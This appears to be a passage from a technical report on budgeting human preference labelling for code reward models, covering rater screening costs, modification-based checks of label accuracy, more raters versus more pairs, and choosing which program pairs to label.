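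Screening is cheap if each rater does a lot of work. A 15-minute test costs $15 per applicant at $60 an hour. If 48% of applicants pass, as in two of the Prolific studies, hiring 20 raters means testing 42 applicants for $630, about 4% of the $15,000. If 250 people each work for one hour, screening costs about $7,800. HelpSteer3-Preference was closer to the second case, with more than 6,400 raters judging roughly 20 to 30 samples each. A small group is cheaper to screen, but each rater's taste has more influence on the labels.

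Developers can also save money by not paying programmers to judge what tools can check. The programmers in Liu and colleagues' study spent about 9 minutes on each efficiency or security comparison and 6.8 minutes on each correctness comparison. They were right on only 59.7% of the security comparisons (with half credit for ties), because they rated 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure. Tests and security analysers can check these properties before any rater sees the code.

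### Paying for a sample of modifications

Judging code by having programmers change it can be expensive. The Simula maintenance project spent €50,000 on twelve projects, but Yamashita and Counsell could use only six of them, so each usable observation cost more than €8,000. Those six took about 478 hours, and the published averages imply about 714 hours for all twelve, or €70 an hour. The expense came more from the length of the projects than from the hourly rate.

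A change to a single function takes much less time. Suppose a rater needs half an hour for each of the two programs in a pair, so one judgment costs $60. Three reading judgments on the same pair cost $15. The developer can collect reading labels for every pair and modification labels for a random sample, then use the sample to estimate how often the reading labels are right.

One rater's choice after a modification is noisy too, so the raw match rate understates the quality of the reading labels. If a single modifying rater agrees with the majority of such raters with probability q, then

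```
share of reading labels that are right = (match rate + q − 1) / (2q − 1)
```

If two modifying raters agree on 65% of pairs, q is about 0.77. A match rate of 66% then means about 80% of the reading labels are right. The formula assumes the two kinds of error are independent and that raters disagree because of noise, not taste. The developer also needs a second modifying rater on some pairs to estimate q.

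Dividing the match rate by 0.54 to correct it also widens its uncertainty. With 100 sampled pairs, the 95% interval is about ±9 points before the correction and ±17 points after it. With 300 pairs, the corrected interval narrows to about ±10 points, but the sample costs $18,000. That is more than the 1,000 reading labels cost, so a sample this large makes little sense for a small dataset. The required sample barely grows with the dataset, however. For 10,000 pairs, whose reading labels cost $150,000, the same check adds 12% to the labeling cost.

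Paying raters by the hour is safer than paying them per change. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), some people wrote feedback on model answers and others edited the answers in response. When the two groups disagreed about a fault, the researchers usually found the feedback writers right, probably because editors who admitted a serious fault had more work to do. Raters paid per change would have a similar reason to make the smallest change that passes the tests, and might then miss the difficulties the exercise is meant to reveal.

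### More pairs or more raters

For $15,000, the developer can collect three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs or one on each of 3,000. If raters make random errors but share the same standards, a label that is right with probability q carries roughly (2q − 1)² as much information about general patterns as a perfect one. A single label that is right 77% of the time is therefore worth 0.29 of a perfect label, and a majority of three such labels, which is right 87% of the time, is worth 0.53. So 3,000 single labels are worth about 875 perfect ones, and 1,000 majority labels are worth about 535.

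For the sample of modifications, it is also better to spend the same hours on more pairs than on more raters per pair. With 300 hours of work, 300 pairs with one rater each give an interval of plus or minus 10 points, while 100 pairs with three raters each give plus or minus 12.

Having three raters judge each pair is the better choice when new pairs are expensive to prepare. If judgments cost $5 each, the threshold is about $7 of preparation per pair. Sampling programs and running tests cost little, but a modification task is more expensive because it needs a realistic change request and new tests.

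Several raters per pair are also worth paying for in the test set, because wrong labels there make a good reward model look bad, and in a small part of the training set, to measure how much raters disagree.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Some pairs are more useful than others for training a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one label is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first program. The product is 0.25 when the two programs' scores are equal, 0.21 when they differ by 0.8, and 0.05 when they differ by 3, because the rater's choice is then almost certain.

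This fits the main finding of *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), that developers should label the pairs for which the current reward model predicts a small gap in scores and spend more of the budget in the early rounds of training. But those experiments used simulated raters and treated every pair as equally costly to label. Real raters probably take longer over close pairs. If they need 10 minutes for a pair with equal scores, 5 for a gap of 0.8 and 3 for a gap of 3, the pair with the 0.8 gap gives the most information per minute (0.043, against 0.025 for equal scores and 0.015 for a gap of 3).

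Labels are also more accurate when the answers being compared differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how often a label puts the better answer first, given the rater's discernment (β) and how much the answers to a prompt vary in quality (σ). About 73% of labels are right when β²σ² is 2, 78% when it is 4, and 84% when it is 10. A developer who can't find better raters can therefore get the same improvement from more varied programs, for example by sampling from several code models.

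The same analysis favours comparing answers to different prompts, because they vary more, but clarity judgments need programs for the same task.

Programs that look different may not differ in quality. Liu and colleagues sampled eight programs per task and chose the pair whose text differed most, yet fewer than half of the pairs received answers without conflict. A more promising procedure is to label a random batch first, train a reward model on it, and use the model's scores to choose pairs with small to moderate score gaps for the next batch. Every batch should still include some random pairs, because the first model may be confidently wrong about a whole kind of code.

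For the test set, the developer can instead choose how many programs to compare per prompt. In the simulations of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), comparing more answers per prompt at the same labelling cost made test accuracy better at predicting results when the reward model picked the best of several outputs. The gains diminished quickly and were not significant when the reward model guided reinforcement learning.

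Raters can also produce more than one training pair from a single reading. In the study where people marked passages, each passage that a rater disliked was used to build a synthetic pair, which gave about 10 pairs per comparison instead of one. For code, raters could mark the lines they find unclear, and a language model could rewrite only those lines. The two versions in each pair would then differ in just one place, making it easier to see what the rater objected to. However, all the pairs from a comparison would depend on one person's reading, and someone would have to check a sample to confirm that the rewritten lines are clearer.
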